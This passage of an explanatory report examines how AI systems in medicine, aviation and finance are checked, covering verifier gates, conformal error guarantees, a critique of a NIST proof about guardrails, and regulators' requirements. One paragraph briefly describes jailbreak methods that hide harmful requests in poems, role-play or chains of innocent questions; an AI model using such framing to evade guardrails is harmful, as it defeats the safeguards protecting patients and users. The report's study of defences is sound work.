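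The ward could test its own gate by deleting the age condition from a copy of the formula and running the test suite on that copy. The suite should reject it, because the copy accepts 90 mg for a five-year-old. If the copy passes, the suite doesn't test for age.

Soni followed the system through six further releases, as the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. The original rules on actions held in every release without modification. The system can tighten its own policy, but a person must approve any loosening. On a ward, though, a stricter policy can cause harm if the gate blocks a needed medicine.

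The evidence has limits, most of which Soni states. The models have between 8 and 291 states and leave out the learned components, such as the program that scores risk. Soni wrote both the system and its tests. Six successful releases don't prove that the next one will be safe.

When each version is tested separately, the chance of wrongly passing at least one grows with the number of versions. Suppose the hospital tests every new model on fresh answers and accepts a 5% chance of passing one that is too error-prone. If it tested 20 such models, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass to 5%, the hospital can divide that 5% among all future versions, using the formula that Khosravi and Huo apply to restarts. Version *j* gets a share of 6/(π²*j*²), and the shares never add up to more than 1. To show an error rate of at most 5%,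 the first version then needs 69 answers without an error and the tenth needs 158, compared with 59 for a single test.

### The NIST proof

Attackers can try new prompts at any time, whether or not the hospital has released a new version. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Its author is the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev. The argument in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement:

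1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt makes a longer one.
2. Only finitely many programs have a length of at most *n* bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is therefore true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one, and output that prompt.
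4. The search program would be short, because writing down the number *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits. For a large *n*, it would be shorter than *n* bits and yet output the prompt, which contradicts what the checker proved.
5. The checker therefore can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true for infinitely many of them.

Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from this. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without determining that length. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt is a finite rule that no prompt can evade, although it is useless. The ward's gate is a more practical example, since no wording of a prompt changes the result of comparing 320 with 300.

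The version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, has another gap. The theorem is about true statements, but in one of this version's two cases, the statement about program length is false. Vassilev still counts the checker's failure to prove that statement as support for the theorem.

The proof also gives no failure rate and no method for finding a successful attack, as Vassilev acknowledges. A hospital therefore can't use it to estimate how likely an attack on its assistant is to succeed.

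Prompt attacks are a better reason for continuous monitoring. Vassilev cites recent tests in which they succeeded against AI agents almost every time, and describes how attackers hide a harmful request in a poem, a role-play or a series of innocent questions. NIST recommends employing people to look for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one they find, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. On the ward, the gate limits the damage from dangerous orders, but a false reply needs a different safeguard, such as a pharmacist doctors can consult before acting on it.

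## What high-assurance sectors use today

The dosing assistant is hypothetical, but researchers have built and tested parts of its design for medicine and aviation, mostly on archived or simulated data. Where a regulator has let an AI act on its own, as in a prescribing pilot in Utah, the main safeguards are a narrow task and human review.

### Extracting facts from medical documents

A verifier needs structured facts, but most medical information is in prose. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) studied how reliably language models can extract those facts. They used GPT-4.1 to extract drugs, conditions and side effects from 1,000 US labels for medicines used in asthma. They also used GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, both from April 2025, to extract findings from 100 chest X-ray reports. Each item's confidence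 score was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, so one low-probability token lowers the score of a whole phrase.

GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels. It got 97.7% of the items right, more than its confidence scores implied. Both models were overconfident on the X-ray reports and often gave near-certain scores to wrong items. Shrestha and Kim attribute this reversal to the documents, since drug labels follow a fixed format while radiologists write in shorthand full of hedges such as "cannot exclude".

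The scoring also differed, which may explain part of the reversal. GPT-5-mini judged whether the label supported each drug-label item. An X-ray item had to match the physicians' annotation exactly in wording and category, so "small effusion" would be wrong if the physicians annotated only "effusion".

Confidence also varied within the drug labels. Shrestha and Kim set a separate threshold for each section, aiming for at most 5% errors among the accepted items:

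| Section of the label | Items | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% |
| Use in children | 1,954 | 100% |

A single threshold for all sections would have accepted everything, because the overall error rate was only 2.3%. But about a quarter of the items in the section on use in children were wrong. That section held less than 2% of the items and about a fifth of the errors.

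With the overall target tightened to 1%, the procedure rejected all 110,664 items. If the scores had perfectly separated right items from wrong ones, it would have needed to reject only 1.3%. On the X-ray reports, with a 10% target, it rejected 19.6% of Llama's items and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's. The two models were about equally good at finding items, but Llama's scores were better at separating right items from wrong ones.

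With the 10% target, 13.0% of Llama's accepted items and 12.4% of GPT-4.1's were wrong in Shrestha and Kim's test data, although they say their method guarantees the target error rate. The method picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on the calibration set, without correcting for sampling error. They also split the data by item, so items from the same report could appear in both halves. A hospital would apply the threshold to new reports, where the error rate might be higher still.

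In an earlier study, *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, Kim, Foty and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of real records, from 10,000 visits to 898 medical practices with three different record systems. They also aimed to limit the share of accepted extractions that are wrong and used a language model as judge. The variety of practices makes the test more realistic, but if the judge consistently overlooks one kind of error, the threshold will let that error through at every practice.

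### Heart-trace reports with a check before release

In *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues combine a conformal method with a verifier. Their system reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A neural network assigns a probability to each of 23 diagnoses, and a search of past recordings finds the diagnoses of similar patients. The system combines these results and lists every diagnosis that passes a threshold.

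The loss is the share of a patient's true diagnoses missing from the list. Adding a diagnosis cannot increase this loss, so conformal risk control applies directly. In about 2,200 archived recordings, the system missed an average of 10.2% of each patient's diagnoses, against a target of 10%.

It achieved this by listing an average of 2.86 diagnoses per recording, while the average recording had about 1.4 true ones. The published figures imply that roughly 58% of the listed diagnoses were wrong. A cardiologist can work with such a list if the report makes clear that the diagnoses are only possibilities.

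Ordinary software then writes a plain base report from the list, and a small language model rewrites it in fluent prose. The verifier rejects the new text if it names a diagnosis outside the list or contains anything that looks like a measurement. The model gets one more attempt, and if that fails too, the doctor receives the base report.

The conformal step limits omissions from the list of diagnoses, but the verifier, as Pham and colleagues describe it, blocks only additions to that list. If the language model drops a heart attack that is on the list, the text still passes, and the 10% limit no longer covers what the doctor reads. The verifier could close this gap by requiring the text to name every listed diagnosis. It would also have to reject text that names a listed diagnosis but denies it, such as "no sign of a heart attack".

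The average is also a poor measure of performance on rare conditions. Only two of the test recordings showed a heart attack in the back wall of the heart, and missing both would raise the average loss by less than 0.1 percentage points. Pham and colleagues leave separate targets for each diagnosis to later work. They don't report how often the verifier blocked a text, and they haven't tried the system in a clinic.

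### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in Utah that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and oversight loosens in stages. The zero-failure formula shows what a clean record would establish at each stage, with 95% confidence:

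| Patients | Physician's role | Upper bound on the error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3.0% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These bounds assume that the cases are independent and alike, and that the physician notices every error. If physicians catch only 80% of errors, 500 cases with no observed errors support a bound of 0.75% instead of 0.6%. Some errors, such as a misdiagnosed rash, may become apparent only weeks later.

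The bound is also much weaker for small groups. Suppose 25 of the 500 patients are pregnant, which makes some topical acne drugs unsuitable for them. Even with no errors among those 25, the true error rate for the group could be as high as 11.3%.

Even a very good AI might not have a clean record. One that averages one error per 1,000 prescriptions has a 39% chance of making at least one in the first 500. The state therefore needs to decide in advance how many errors it will accept, and of what kind.

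Weekly samples can be slow to reveal a change. If an update raised the error rate to 2% and physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would have a one-in-three chance of seeing an error in any given week and an 80% chance of seeing at least one within four weeks.

The short drug list acts as a gate, while the evidence on error rates comes from ordinary sampling, not conformal prediction. England's standards for health software start from the safety case instead and don't prescribe a statistical method.

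### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation's requirements for machine learning are more detailed than medicine's but still unfinished. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, compare the European and American approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Both approaches build on the existing assurance levels for aircraft functions, which run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would have minor effects.

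The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes general guidance first. Initially, it will accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B, and only if developers train the model on labelled examples before installation. It asks for "learning assurance", evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. One objective is to quantify a bound on how well the model generalises to new data.

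The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. Its test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. The function is classed as level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with the rules, and recorded it in an approved document. The FAA also wants applicants to set requirements for the finished model's expected error and for the confidence in its output.

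EASA's general rules for AI are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to different branches of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its technical guidance, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and operations without a human present. EASA's (2026) September summary of the rules' status, prepared for a conference of aviation authorities, lists guidance and research projects but no approved AI system.

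The international standard meant to bring the two approaches together is also late. European and American standards bodies are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material is due in June 2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process more than tests of the finished model.

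There is no public evidence that EASA or the draft standard accepts a conformal guarantee as proof of compliance. Conformal prediction does not appear in EASA's September summary. An applicant could perhaps offer a conformal result as evidence of expected error, but would have to show that the calibration data represent real flights. EASA already asks for evidence that the data are representative, and for a plan to detect changes after deployment.

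EASA is more open to independent checks. It says that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification, a formal approval of the tool itself, if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Proof-carrying code relies on the same reasoning. EASA's statement applies to tools that organisations use in their work, such as software that drafts documents, and not to AI systems that help fly aircraft.

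### Finding a runway

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a possible landing aid. A neural network draws a box around the runway in a camera image, and later steps calculate the aircraft's position from the contents of the box. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the corners may be missing and the position becomes unreliable.

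Standard detectors rarely draw a box that contains the whole runway. Two detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual measure, which rewards overlap. They scored about 1 when a detection counted only if the box also contained the entire runway.

To fix this, Zouzou and colleagues measured how far each side of the predicted box fell short in the calibration images and moved the sides outwards accordingly. They allowed the box to fail in 30% of cases, so each of its four sides could fail in 7.5%. The new boxes were 11% to 16% larger in each direction on average, and contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of test images. Under the stricter measure, the scores rose to between 53 and 57.

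A landing system couldn't rely on a box that cuts off part of the runway in a quarter of images. The data would probably have supported a stricter target, up to 99.8% if the researchers calibrated on four-fifths of their 2,315 test images, as their description implies. But a stricter target requires larger boxes, which make the later steps less accurate. In a September 2025 presentation, Zouzou and colleagues described the landing system as a research use case that several companies and institutes are studying.

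The guarantee also depends on which images count as normal. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used the same collection of images to test three kinds of monitor for a runway detector:

| Monitor | What it checks | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Position and attitude against written limits | The aircraft is rolling by more than 10° |
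| Input data | Brightness and other image properties against the training images | Fog makes the image unusually pale |
| Model behaviour | The detector's internal values against those from correct detections | The detector mistakes a road for a runway |

The first monitor is a verifier, and engineers can test and certify its rules like any other software. It can't detect fog, because fog changes the image but not the aircraft's position. The other two monitors learn from data. Dario and colleagues list conformal prediction as one possible method for the third, though their experiment used a different method.

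About 36% of the training images were outside the written limits, as were some of the test images. The coverage that Zouzou and colleagues measured is therefore an average that includes approaches this monitor would reject. Engineers could make the guarantee more relevant by calibrating only on images within those limits, since those are the conditions in which the detector would run.

Conformal prediction can also be calibrated on failures alone, which matters when failures are rare. Feldman, Harp and colleagues simulated test flights until 50 had exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration (*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, 2025). They used those 50 flights to set an alarm that should miss at most a chosen share of dangerous flights, however rare such flights are. Their method kept the missed share within the target. But the alarm counts as successful if it sounds a quarter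 of a second before the limit is exceeded, about as long as a simple human reaction takes. With only 50 failures, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below about 2%.

### Exact answers for collision avoidance

Aviation also has a problem, collision avoidance, where a check can cover every case. A collision-avoidance system tells pilots to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers calculate the best advice for each combination of distance, direction and speed, and store it in a table. The table for next-generation systems needs at least 4 GiB of memory, more than current flight computers have.

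A neural network can imitate the table in less space, but it makes some mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, correct them in three steps:

1. Train the network on every entry in the table.
2. Compare the network's advice with the table at every entry.
3. Store the correct advice for each entry the network got wrong.

At run time, the system checks the list of exceptions first and runs the network only if the input is not listed. The combined system, called a safety net, therefore matches the table at every entry.

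| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
|---|---|---|
| Entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and exceptions | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

This result has no ε or δ, because the researchers checked every entry instead of a sample. They argue that it meets EASA's objective on generalisation better than a statistical bound could. But a real aircraft's position and speed can fall between entries. The safety net then rounds them to the nearest entry, while the original system interpolates between several, so the two can give different advice. The proof also depends on the table being right.

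The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues worked with simplified systems, one of which assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The 4 GiB figure is for a much more detailed system. For the simplified ones, a plain table with one byte of advice per entry would take only about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets take. The method has not yet been shown to save space at full scale.

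Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier project that combined formal verification of such a system with a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. The project relied on exact evidence and did not use conformal guarantees.

### Railway signals

Rail researchers have taken a similar approach to the runway work. Zouzou and colleagues note that a 2023 study led by Andéol, who is affiliated with the French railway company SNCF and a university, applied conformal prediction and conformal risk control to detecting railway signals. The runway study uses the rail study's measure of how much the boxes have to grow.

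Besides drawing a bounding box that contains the signal, a train's system has to identify the signal's colour and the track it governs, and each of those steps needs its own evidence. Britain's railway safety cases would be an established place for that evidence. The signal detector was part of a research study and was not in service.

### Finance, insurance and public administration

Banks, insurers and public offices work with written rules, which suit verifiers. A payment system that blocks transfers above a clerk's limit can block an AI agent's transfers in the same way. AWS sells Automated Reasoning checks for answers in ordinary language, but the published error rates come from its own researchers. A search up to December 2026 found no bank, insurer, public body or regulator that had reported how often such checks are wrong in actual use.

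The EU's AI Act treats several uses in these sectors as high-risk, including credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding eligibility for public benefits. It requires risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, but doesn't prescribe a verifier or a conformal guarantee. A verifier would meet only part of these requirements. It could confirm that a lender's refusal follows from its written income limit, but not that the limit treats applicants fairly.

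### No deployed system with all three

The same search found no deployed system that combines a verifier, a conformal guarantee and a safety case. Companies may have built one without publishing it. The closest public examples combine two of the tools or use only one:

| System | Verifier | Conformal method | Safety case | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-trace reports | Yes | Yes | None described | Tests on archived data |
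| Runway detector with larger boxes | No | Yes | None described | Research |
| Collision avoidance, earlier project | Yes | No | Yes | Research |
| Acne prescriptions in Utah | A fixed list of drugs | No, physicians review cases | Not known | Pilot with patients |
| Automated Reasoning checks | Yes | No | Left to the customer | On sale |

One obstacle is a shortage of labels. Shrestha and Kim used a language model to judge 128,906 items, which would have taken a pharmacist more than 1,000 hours at 30 seconds per item. Physicians had annotated the X-ray reports but marked only 88 findings as uncertain, too few to set a reliable threshold in the category where the models did worst.

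Specifications are scarce too. Collision avoidance can be checked exactly because it has a complete table of correct advice, but nobody has a comparable table for deciding whether an image shows a runway or whether a rash is acne. In those tasks, a verifier can check only the surrounding conditions, such as the aircraft's position or the list of permitted drugs.

Each change to the system adds work. EASA's guidance requires a new analysis of the effects of any change to the hardware or software that runs a model. Recalibrating the ward's reply filter for a new model would take 83 hours of labelling if a pharmacist needs five minutes for each of 1,000 questions, and the safety case would then need revising. Aircraft makers may have to do much of the work twice if the FAA and EASA continue to ask for different evidence.

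Few reviewers have all the necessary skills. EASA suggests that aviation authorities form groups with experts in safety, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. The medical studies show why one specialist may not be enough. A statistician could approve the heart-trace system's limit on missed diagnoses without noticing that the verifier lets the language model delete a diagnosis. An expert in formal logic could accept Shrestha and Kim's 10% guarantee without asking why 13% of the accepted items were wrong.

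Regulators have given companies little reason to overcome these obstacles. EASA, the FAA and the NHS do not require companies to combine verifiers, conformal guarantees and safety cases, and Utah let an AI prescribe to patients with a short drug list and a physician's review as safeguards.
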